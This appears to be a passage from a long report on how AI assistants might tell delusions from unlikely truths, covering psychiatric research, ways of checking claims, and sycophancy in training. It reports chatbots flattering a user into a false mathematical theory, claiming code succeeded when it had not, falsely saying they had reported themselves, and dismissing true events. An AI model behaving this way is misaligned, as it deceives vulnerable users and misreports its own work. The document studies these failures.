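The evidence is less clear on whether haste goes with delusions or with psychosis in general. Dudley and colleagues found that patients with current delusions asked for only 0.6 fewer beads than patients without them. But *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan, 2017) found that patients with schizophrenia were hastier while they had delusions, and that those without current delusions were no hastier than healthy people. Fear doesn't seem to explain the haste, since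 the review *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* reports it in people with firmly held delusions but not in people with equally firm anxious beliefs.

More recent work has raised doubts about the task. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (Doherty, Weber and colleagues, 2025) pooled 42 studies with 7,604 participants and found no meaningful relationship between haste and scores on questionnaires about delusion-like beliefs. People with current delusions were still hastier than the general population. *On the multi-causal nature of jumping to conclusions in psychosis* (Moritz, Wille and colleagues, 2025) tested 801 members of the public on a video version of the task, and 24% of them answered illogically or carelessly. The more paranoid participants were still hastier after the researchers matched the groups for carelessness. In a treatment trial described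 in *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, 53% of 300 patients and 41% of 51 healthy people jumped to conclusions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Patients with current delusions probably decide a little faster on average, but the difference is far too small to show whether a particular person has delusions.

The bias against disconfirmatory evidence seems more relevant, because it resembles the fixedness in the psychiatric definition of delusion. *Belief Revision and Delusions* describes an experiment in which patients with schizophrenia and delusions saw a picture appear piece by piece. Early on, it could have been a fish or a seal, but further pieces showed that it was a mermaid. These patients lowered their ratings of "fish" less than the healthy participants and other psychiatric patients did, even though the picture was unrelated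 to their delusions.

Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, reviewed 16 meta-analyses and graded their evidence. For the bias against disconfirmatory evidence, they found effects ranging from small-to-medium to medium-to-large, but the evidence was poor or at best poor to moderate. The evidence for a link between inflexible beliefs and conviction in a delusion was moderate to high. But some of those studies measured inflexibility with the Maudsley interview, and Samson and colleagues warn that its questions overlap with the symptoms and may have inflated the effect. A patient who is completely convinced of a delusion will naturally say that he couldn't be mistaken, so his answer about flexibility is partly a measure of his conviction.

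### The same signs in people who are right

These studies compared people who have delusions with healthy people or other patients. An assistant needs to compare people who have persecutory delusions with people who really are being persecuted. The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose that 80% of people with a persecutory delusion sleep badly, along with 70% of people whose employer is retaliating against them and 15% of everyone else (all invented figures). Bad sleep then has a likelihood ratio for delusion of 5.3 when compared with everyone else, but only 1.1 when compared with real targets of retaliation, so it barely helps to tell those targets from people with delusions.

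Someone who has reported her employer and is suffering for it has good reason to think about little else. Colleagues avoid her, and she stops trusting them because one of them may be passing on what she says. She lies awake, and her friends get tired of the subject. A psychiatrist could accurately describe her as preoccupied, suspicious, isolated and sleepless.

A study of patients supports treating some of these signs as effects of misery rather than delusion. In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026) tested 75 people who had been in hospital with acute psychosis. Patients with more anxiety, low mood and repetitive thinking tended to find their delusions more distressing and preoccupying, but not to believe them more firmly. Firmer belief was linked only to poor updating on new evidence, and that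 link became marginal after the researchers corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.06). The study included only patients, so it can't show how someone who really is being targeted would score. But if distress and preoccupation follow anxiety even in psychosis, they should also be common in people with good reason to be anxious.

The verdicts in the table below are reasoned estimates, because there seems to be no study that compares messages from the two groups.

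| Sign in the text | Would a real target of retaliation show it? | Does it separate the two groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible content | Rarely, unless they are also ill or speaking figuratively | Yes, but only for the impossible part |
| Trivial events read as messages | Often in a mild form, such as checking every parked car | Partly, if the supposed messages are elaborate |
| A plot that absorbs every objection | Sometimes, because real cover-ups also recruit people | Partly, depending on why the user added each person |
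| No answer to "what would change your mind?" | Less often, since many can name a document or a witness | Probably quite well |
| Sudden onset with little sleep | Often, because retaliation can start on a particular day | Hardly |
| Grounds that do not bear on the claim | Often, mixed with grounds that do | Only if there are no better grounds |
| Preoccupation, distrust and isolation | Nearly always | No |

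A growing plot is the hardest of these to judge. The Watergate plot grew as officials who had nothing to do with the burglary helped to hide it. If the nurse writes that the head of human resources is now involved, the assistant needs to know what she did. She may have deleted an email, or she may only have said that she found no record of the deaths, which an honest official would also say if no record existed.

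Asking what would change the person's mind probably works better, because someone with real evidence has usually thought about this. It can still fail with a whistleblower who, after two years of official denials, answers that nothing the hospital says could convince her. Before deciding that her belief is fixed, an assistant should ask whether evidence from outside the hospital could change her mind.

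Sleeplessness, distress and preoccupation also tend to occur together, so an assistant that multiplies the odds separately for each one treats the effects of one bad month as three independent pieces of evidence. The absence of signs is only weak evidence against a delusion, because a man with delusional disorder can write a calm, well-organised letter about his neighbours, with dates. He can also ask another AI to tidy the letter first, which would remove much of what his wording could have revealed.

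Even someone who read these signs perfectly could be wrong about whether a belief is true. Mollath's letters would have looked delusional on several rows of the table, but he was right about the transfers.

### How well people and machines read such messages

The closest thing to a test of models as readers is a study of delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief in their replies to each other. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them. They then checked 560 of the model's decisions against the majority view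 of three human raters.

The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time (kappa = 0.566). The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more (kappa = 0.613).

The model's mistakes were mostly false alarms. It missed only 8 of the 191 cases in which the human majority thought a code applied, but the majority disagreed with 116 of the 299 cases it marked. Half of the sample was messages the model had already marked, so positive cases were far more common in it than in real chats. In the other half, drawn at random, the model was right 87% of the time, but a rater who never marked anything would have been right 91% of the time. Of the 49 messages the model marked in that half, 30 were false alarms. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

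The check covered only 20 messages for the code most relevant here, a user expressing a delusion. The model agreed with the human majority on 14 of them (kappa 0.40), and the three human raters were unanimous on 13. One more match would have raised the model's agreement with the majority from 70% to 75%.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that the model could tell a delusion from an unpopular truth. The researchers left out chats with no sign of delusion, and they state that their codes cannot classify a conversation as delusional or not. The sample had no case like the nurse's. The matching code for chatbots also covers "socially implausible" beliefs, which is close to the standard Maher criticized. Martha Mitchell's story would have seemed socially implausible to most people in 1972.

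Moore, Mock and colleagues' *DelusionEval* (2026) repeats the 77.9% agreement figure from the earlier study with Gemini. But *DelusionEval* uses a different model, GPT-5.1, to rate chatbots' replies, so the figure doesn't measure GPT-5.1's accuracy, let alone its ability to recognise a deluded user.

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations, and reports that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This figure could be misread in a similar way, because the experts were judging whether a reply was desirable, not whether the user was deluded. Two clinicians could agree that a man is psychotic but disagree about whether a breathing exercise would help him. If half of the replies were desirable (an assumption, since OpenAI doesn't give the share), 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. That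 is a little above what the fifty psychiatrists achieved when they judged bizarre delusions from written descriptions, though the two groups were answering different questions.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a language model can sort delusional, conspiratorial and ordinary beliefs. Moore and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a classifier to identify delusional spirals. A useful test would need messages from people whose claims somebody later investigated, including many who turned out to be right. If human raters labelled the messages from the text alone, a model could score perfectly by repeating their mistakes.

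Models may also show some of the reasoning patterns they would have to detect in users. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) gave language models questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs. The models tended to agree moderately that nothing happens by coincidence and that someone is hiding the truth, but they rejected belief in UFOs. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on ten conspiracy scenarios, and every model's average rating was closer to belief than to disbelief. Questionnaire answers don't reliably predict how a model would treat a frightened user, but a model inclined to reject coincidence as an explanation is badly suited to judging whether the grey car is a coincidence.

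### Separating "I believe it" from "it is true"

A model has to distinguish what someone believes from what is true before it can judge how they hold the belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of questions that tests this ability. In one task, the user states "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true, but models answer yes less often when X is false.

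In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this task with ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) and 18 ways of stating a belief. With "I believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. With "I am certain", the gap grew to 49 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

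The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 43% of the sampled answers, the model mainly checked whether X was true, though it hadn't been asked to. When it did this with a false claim, it answered correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 76% when it reasoned in other ways. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for the four most ordinary phrasings, such as "I think" and "I believe". Requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37%. So the models were mostly able to do the task but were checking facts instead of answering the question they were asked.

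The experiment is artificial. It uses multiple-choice questions in a single exchange, and the claims it tests are clearly true or clearly false, unlike the nurse's claim. The largest model Nguyen and Salim tested had 70 billion parameters. They did not test the leading commercial systems, which may do better.

But the mistake is worrying in an assistant that is trying to assess a user. People with delusions are often certain, and "I am certain" was among the phrasings that caused the most trouble. A model meant to assess how the man with the neighbours reasons could easily start assessing whether the signals exist, then treat its answer as a finding about him. Forbidding it to check facts would not be a safe remedy because, as Nguyen and Salim warn, the same instruction could suppress corrections a user needs.

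## What can be checked, and how checking fails

The wording of a message is mostly evidence about its writer. To find out whether a claim is true, an assistant has to check it, and how much it can check depends mainly on the subject. It can test a mathematical proof or a program without trusting the sender, and it can look up a public event if it has search. It can check whether an uploaded document is consistent with itself, but it can rarely tell whether the document is genuine. It can find out almost nothing about what happened on a hospital ward or in a street at night.

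### Allan Brooks's new mathematics

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that after 36 messages ChatGPT was telling him he had "pierced the veil". Within days Brooks and ChatGPT had a theory in which numbers change over time, and ChatGPT named it chronoarithmics.

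Brooks had not finished high school, and he doubted the theory from the start. The New York Times counted more than 50 requests for a reality check in his transcript, in an article DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". A week later he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside their conversation, and it assured him that it wasn't. These were sensible questions, but he was asking the chatbot to assess its own earlier statements, so the answers gave him no new evidence.

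Brooks also asked for proof, which was a better idea. ChatGPT began by writing real programs to break encryption, but when they made little progress, it reported success. It also falsely said it could keep working while he slept. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Times that language models often "cheat like crazy" when asked for code to verify something. Brooks couldn't read the code, so he had to rely on ChatGPT's account of it.

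A claim to be able to break codes is easy to test. A stranger can encrypt a sentence, keep the key, and ask the claimant what the sentence is. A flattering chatbot can't influence the result. ChatGPT had urged Brooks to warn security agencies and experts, and he came close to such a test when one cryptographer replied with puzzles for him to crack. Nearly everyone else ignored him. ChatGPT told him that people weren't answering because his findings were so serious, and that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable", and he began looking through the curtains for a black van.

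Google's chatbot, Gemini, ended the episode only on Brooks's second attempt. Milton reports that Brooks first described the theory to it in leading terms, and Gemini replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein. On May 24 he opened a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks spent half an hour relaying messages between Gemini and ChatGPT until ChatGPT said that it had made everything up.

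The Times then tested whether another model would have done better from the beginning. Its reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation, each under 20 messages long, and asked for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation they were given. The fresh start and the neutral wording therefore probably mattered more than the change of model. Newer models seem to perform better with a long history. 404 Media describes a study that compared replies to a delusional user at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the lowest risk.

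Gemini was right, but it hadn't checked Brooks's claim either. It ran no code and saw no formulas it could have tested. It correctly judged that people who say they have broken all modern encryption with a chatbot's help are almost always wrong, and it would probably have given a similar answer to someone who really had done it. The new conversation gave Brooks a base rate, which he badly needed after three weeks of hearing that he was the exception.

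Clinicians disagree about whether he was ill. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. His own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. An assistant could have established that the encryption was unbroken without settling whether he was ill.

Even ChatGPT's confession included a false claim. Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, and it told him it had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript (Fortune, 2025), knew that ChatGPT had no way to do this, and OpenAI confirmed it. When an assistant says it has run a test, searched the web or filed a report, the claim is unverified until the user can see the output.

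### An amateur with a real proof

Liam Price, who got a correct proof of an Erdős problem from ChatGPT in April 2026, looks a lot like Brooks on paper. Nature says he has no formal training in mathematics and has not yet attended university. Brooks knew what he had supposedly discovered, but Price told Scientific American that he hadn't known what the problem was, because he was just giving the AI Erdős problems on an idle Monday to see what came out.

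But Price asked for something that could be checked and found wrong. In his prompt, which a reader posted in pr337h4m's forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, he asked for a "full unconditional proof or disproof" of a stated problem. Either result would have satisfied him, so he had no preferred answer for the model to agree with. The model worked for 80 minutes, and Price sent the result to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was unusual and alerted specialists.

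The problem itself is exact enough for a stranger to check. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, so {4, 6, 9} is primitive and {4, 6, 12} is not. Erdős gave each such set A a score:

f(A) = the sum of 1 / (a × log a) over every number a in A

Here log is the natural logarithm. The set {4, 6, 9} scores about 0.32, and the set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in the 1960s that if all the numbers in a set are very large, the score can't be much more than 1. The best earlier upper bound for such sets, by the Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman, was about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto et al., 2026) proved that if every number is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus a constant divided by log x. The paper has eight authors, including Price, Lichtman and Tao.

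Their method came from ChatGPT's output. It starts with a large number and repeatedly divides it by randomly chosen factors, producing a chain such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so no chain can contain more than one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that the chain passes through each member therefore add up to 1 or less. With the right rule for choosing the factors, those probabilities are close to the terms in Erdős's score, so the score cannot be much more than 1. The ingredients were well known, but Alexeev and colleagues think specialists had overlooked the approach since 1935. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had tried the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

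Nobody could have written a paragraph like that about chronoarithmics. Tao complained that Brooks's material blurred technical terms with looser meanings of the same words, which left no definite statement to prove or refute. An assistant can look for this problem before it knows whether a theory is right. If the amateur with the eleven pages can state his theorem in two sentences using defined terms, somebody can check it. Otherwise, his work isn't yet a proof of anything, and telling him so is kinder and more accurate than calling it impossible.

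Price was not the only person to solve an Erdős problem with AI. By February 2026, AI tools had helped to solve around 100 of Erdős's 1,179 conjectures, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). Many of the early successes came from finding existing solutions in the literature, but others were new. Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) credits Benjamin Grayzel, a master's student in computer science, with the first complete solution to problem 659, which he found using Gemini 3 Pro. In late May, Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) counted two significant AI-generated solutions in the previous month, including Price's. It described both uproar and interest among mathematicians.

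The old rule that amateurs never solve famous problems is therefore a worse guide than it was in 2024, but it still has some use. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, giving each system $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Bloom chose the problems for interest and difficulty from those left after months of AI attempts, so the result understates what an amateur could achieve on an easier problem. But it suggests that most people who paste a hard open problem into a chatbot still won't get a proof.

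Amateurs who ask a chatbot for a proof may well get something that only looks like one. Correct notation and a confident layout used to suggest that an author had some training, but now anyone can get both from a chatbot. Nobody counts the false proofs that AI has written for amateurs, but there are surely far more of them than there used to be, so an assistant can't treat a polished manuscript as evidence that the proof is correct. Checking has also become much easier, which helps the amateur. An assistant that would once have had to rely on how often amateur proofs turn out to be right can now often examine the proof itself.

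### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to check. Once a statement and its proof are written in Lean, a small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they feel about it. Math Inc., an AI company, put a version of the proof of Price's problem into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only Lean proofs in their test, so no AI can score by persuading a judge.

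If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A reader still has to check that the proof is complete, because Lean lets an author write the word "sorry" in place of a missing argument or add new axioms. A beginner's file can run, with a warning, with its hardest step missing. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any the author added and any use of "sorry", so an assistant that can run Lean will find these gaps in seconds.

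It is harder to check that the formal statement means what the user thinks it means. For convenience, Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0. A user can therefore prove in Lean that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0 by choosing x = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. The proof is valid, but it concerns Lean's version of division. The same convention affects Erdős's score for the set {1}, which requires dividing by zero because log 1 is 0. Alexeev and colleagues exclude that set. Lean would give it a score of 0, which happens to be harmless here.

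One word can decide whether a conjecture is true. The Banks–Martin conjecture compares the scores of primitive sets whose members are built only from a chosen collection of primes. The original version is false if the collection may include 2, but Alexeev and colleagues proved a revised version for odd primes. If an amateur announces a Lean proof of "the Banks–Martin conjecture", an assistant has to check whether the formal statement is restricted to odd primes before accepting the claim. This takes far less work than reading the proof, since the statement may be five lines long and the proof five thousand.

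Sometimes only part of a result is formalised in Lean. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a package based on another proof that Barreto and Price obtained from GPT-5.4 Pro, about a quantity called H(n). The package's description gives an exact formula for how fast H(n) grows, but half of the argument is an upper bound by Brian and Larson that the package does not formalise. A user who said that a computer had verified the whole formula would be making a small mistake unrelated to delusion.

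A failed check is much less informative than a successful one. If Lean rejects the amateur's proof, he may have mistranslated a good argument. If an assistant finds a real error on page seven, that proof fails, but the conjecture may still be true. Even a successful check doesn't show that the result is new or important, or that two professors ignored his emails.

Programs are somewhat harder to check than proofs, because running without errors proves very little. Even a program that only prints "encryption broken" will do that. By his own account, Brooks ran code with ChatGPT's guidance and had no idea what the code did. A useful test compares the output with an answer that the program's author did not supply. If a program gives 37 and 73 as the factors of 2,701, anyone can multiply them to check.

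Sometimes a competent person can check a claim just by opening the files. Milton also describes Joe Alary, a man in his fifties from Toronto, who spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that he thought would lead to a unified theory of physics. Programmers he hired looked at his work and found meaningless blocks of pseudo-code, text that looks like a program but does not run. An assistant without his history of flattering conversations could have told him this on the first day, if he had uploaded a file and asked what it did.

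### Public events and the knowledge cutoff

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, an editor at WIRED asked several AI assistants about it. "That didn't happen," ChatGPT replied, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that any sensational claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

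ChatGPT also suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media could have caused the confusion. This made the false dismissal worse, because it gave a person who had read an accurate newspaper that morning a plausible explanation of how somebody had deceived him.

The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid. Its training text repeatedly described Maduro as president, with nothing to mark when that would stop being true. The model would have had no information about a capture whether or not one had happened. Its ignorance of an event after the cutoff therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. The model did have some reason for doubt, since the United States very rarely captures foreign presidents. That justified a search, or an answer such as "I would not have heard".

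The cutoff doesn't fully explain the error, because ChatGPT could search the web. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, who wrote the CJR article, asked it the same question on January 5 and got the right answer from a search. Since OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, they blame the automatic system that decides which questions need a search. Marcus thought OpenAI had patched this problem within hours, which would also account for the better answer. Both explanations could be correct, and users can't see the routing or a patch. As late as April, the blog In That Howling Infinite published a long dispute with ChatGPT about Maduro (*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, 2026).

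Perplexity's excuse is more troubling. A spokesman told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and CJR explains that such a flag can lead a model to use less computing on the answer. If so, the claim got less checking because it sounded implausible. To tell unlikely truths from delusions, an assistant needs to check implausible claims more than dull ones, which can go unchecked with little harm. If it searches only when a claim already seems somewhat plausible, it will keep confirming its first impression.

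Gemini 3 made a similar mistake about the date. The day before Google released it in 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told it what year it was, and it rejected the date. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it dismissed his evidence and suggested he was trying to mislead it. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts that it accepted the date and apologised once it could search.

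Gemini had a fair reason to distrust Karpathy's proofs, since a user can fake a screenshot. A commenter on the forum post *Gemini's hypothetical present* wondered whether the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist manipulation, since manipulation often involves getting a model to believe something strange about its situation. That guess is reasonable, but Gemini still had no good reason to be sure that the year was 2024. Every conversation with a released model takes place after its training data ends, usually by many months, so the safest assumption was that the date was probably later than it thought.

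Anthropic now writes this assumption into Claude's standing instructions. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, gives a cutoff at the end of June 2026. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. The rule for later events is that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims it can't verify without a search. It should also mention that its information may be out of date and point the user to web search.

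If the model had followed the rule, it would not have given the reply about Maduro. Claude can follow the rule and still think some claims about events after its training cutoff are more likely than others. It would neither confirm nor deny a report that a minister has changed or a report that the moon has split in two, but it could say that it would expect the second to have made the news. The rule doesn't help with events before the cutoff that the training text omitted, which include most events in a hospital.

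A search can also fail. It may find nothing in the first minutes after an event and too much later, when reputable sources can disagree even about trivial facts. For example, Physics World describes Price as an amateur from the US, while Nature reports that he lives in south-west England. An assistant that stops at its first result could wrongly correct a user.

### Documents from the user

A user who wants an assistant to believe something private will often upload a document as evidence, and the assistant can check whether it is consistent. If the nurse sends a spreadsheet of deaths on her ward, the assistant can add up the columns, look for patients who appear twice, and compare the dates with those in her message. If she sends a memo dated Monday, 3 March 2026, it can work out that 3 March was a Tuesday.

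None of this shows that the document is authentic. Real hospitals send memos with the wrong weekday, and a forger can use a chatbot to get the weekday right. Consistency used to be somewhat better evidence, because inventing forty patient records that agreed with one another took hours, but now it takes a minute. The nurse could also have uploaded a genuine spreadsheet without the sheet that listed deaths after transfer, perhaps because she didn't know it existed.

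An honest user can supply a false document without knowing it. ChatGPT gave Brooks "disclosure packages" for the agencies he was contacting, and later a PDF titled "gaslighting log". If he had uploaded one of the packages to another assistant, he would have been telling the truth about where he got it and what it contained. An assistant should therefore consider who produced a document and whether an AI helped write it, not just whether the user seems sincere.

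Pictures have the same problem. The capture of Maduro was real, but many of the photographs of it were not. AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* examined a widely shared image of him on a tarmac among American soldiers. Google's SynthID detector found in it the invisible watermark that Google's image generator adds to its pictures. People pass on bad evidence for true beliefs too. An assistant that concluded from the fake image that the capture hadn't happened would have been wrong.

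Such detectors work well only when they find a watermark, which shows that a particular company's tool made or altered the image. A missing watermark shows very little, because many tools don't add one. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) says only that detectors like SynthID make *some* AI content easier to spot. If the nurse uploads a photograph of a grey car outside her house and the detector finds nothing, the car was probably there, but the photograph can't show why.

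To go further, somebody has to obtain the information from a source the user doesn't control. Mollath's bank could look up the transfers he had described, and a regulator can ask a hospital for its own list of deaths. An assistant normally can't demand records. The most it can do with a document is work out which detail someone with access to the records could most easily confirm.

### Private events

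When only a few people witnessed an event, an assistant has little to go on besides the user's word. Anthropic's instructions acknowledge that Claude's understanding of a situation depends on what the user tells it, which it "is not able to verify". An assistant can still search, but it may wrongly treat an empty result as a refutation.

A search that finds no evidence for a claim counts more heavily against it if there would be evidence to find were the claim true. The figures in the table are invented, and the last column is the second column divided by the third.

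| Claim | Chance of finding nothing if it is true | Chance of finding nothing if it is false | Likelihood ratio of an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| American forces captured a president yesterday | 0.1% | 98% | 0.001 |
| A regulator fined the nurse's hospital last year for hiding deaths | 5% | 99% | 0.05 |
| The hospital is hiding deaths now | 98% | 99.5% | 0.98 |
| A grey car followed the nurse home on Tuesday | 100% | 100% | 1 |

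If each claim started with a probability of 50%, a search that found nothing would lower the probability of the capture to 0.1% and that of the fine to about 5%. The probability of the hidden deaths would fall only slightly below 50%, and that of the car would stay at 50%. An assistant that tells the nurse "I found no evidence of this" after such a search is accurate, but most people will take it to mean "this probably isn't happening".

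A web search finds little about secret wrongdoing because the people responsible try to keep it hidden, and the first person to report it will nearly always be asking about something that isn't on the web yet. The documents stay inside the organisation, the employees who have seen them are afraid for their jobs, and a victim who settles a claim may have to promise silence. The bank's audit of Mollath's claims stayed secret for nine years, so a search during that time would have missed the best evidence that he was right about the transfers.

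A lack of reports is stronger evidence against a claim when thousands of people would have to keep the secret, as Grimes's formula implies, or when the claimed event would have public consequences. For example, an employer can hide a memo more easily than a factory fire.

Search results can also wrongly support the user's claims. At ChatGPT's suggestion, Brooks described himself on LinkedIn as an independent security researcher. An assistant that searched his name to check his expertise could have accepted the profile as evidence, although its only basis was another chatbot's suggestion. If an assistant searched for symptoms in the words used by the man with the neighbours, it would find plenty of results, many from people who share his belief but have never been near his flat. An assistant has to check where a page's information came from before counting the page as independent support.

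Most private claims can be partly checked against public sources. An assistant can't see the nurse's ward records, but it may find the hospital's published mortality figures and the rules for compiling them. If the hospital lists deaths after transfer in a separate table under those rules, the assistant can show her the table and ask whether the missing patients are there. If the rules require every death to appear in the figure she saw, her discrepancy is harder to explain innocently. She would still have to compare the names herself, or find a regulator who can.

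## How the pull to agree distorts the judgement

An assistant can check everything available to it and still give the nurse a bad answer, because its developers trained it to write replies that people like, and people tend to like hearing that they are right.

### Why training rewards agreement

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. This method can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, trace the flattery to users, who often give good ratings to replies they find agreeable and spend more time with bots that agree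 with them. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, add that raters favour answers that fit what they already believe, and sometimes put comfort ahead of facts.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time (an invented figure). In the standard formula, the gap between the two scores is then the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. Full training would change the odds that the model agrees as follows:

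new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

β is a setting that limits how far training can move the model from where it started. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that used to agree in half of such cases would agree in 88% of them. Real training stops short of this and includes other rewards, some of which penalize flattery.

Those other rewards can fail. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users heavily. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

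Praise is only one kind of agreement, and other kinds may be worse. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, rated praise of the user separately from acceptance of the user's premise, and found that the two did not reliably occur together. Several of the most damaging replies in their tests contained no compliments. If the man with the neighbours asks where to put his bed to avoid the signals, an assistant that recommends the far wall has accepted his premise without flattering him.

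The conversation itself adds to the pull to agree, because the model predicts its reply from all the text so far. A hundred messages that treat a belief as true make it more likely that the next one will too.

### A model of a flattered user

Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether agreement alone could lead a careful person into a false belief. They built a mathematical model of a user who always applies Bayes' rule correctly and wants to know which of two statements is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model's world, they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

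1. The user states a view, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot draws two data points, like two headlines from that day's news. Each supports the true statement with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one data point. With probability π (pi), it gives whatever reply will most strengthen the view she has just stated, and invents the data if it has to. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
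4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The bot has no plan to convince her of anything. It only supports what she said last.

Since she thinks the bot is impartial, she gives each data point a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). She starts at even odds and needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99% sure. Eleven more points for the false view than against it bring her odds to 1.5^11, or about 86 to 1, and a twelfth brings them to about 130 to 1. A user who started at 1% would need a net 23 points to be 99% sure.

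Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false statement. This almost never happened with an impartial bot (π = 0). An unlucky run of true data can mislead the user this badly, but the chance would be only (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%, even in an endless conversation. With a bot that always flattered (π = 1), the user became that sure in half of the conversations. Even a π of 0.1 raised the rate significantly.

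The users in these simulations split into two groups because small early differences grow. After one supporting reply the user is at 60%, so she is more likely to state the same view and get support for it again. To separate this effect from plain inaccuracy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up random data regardless of what the user had said. It also misled users, but less often at every value of π above zero.

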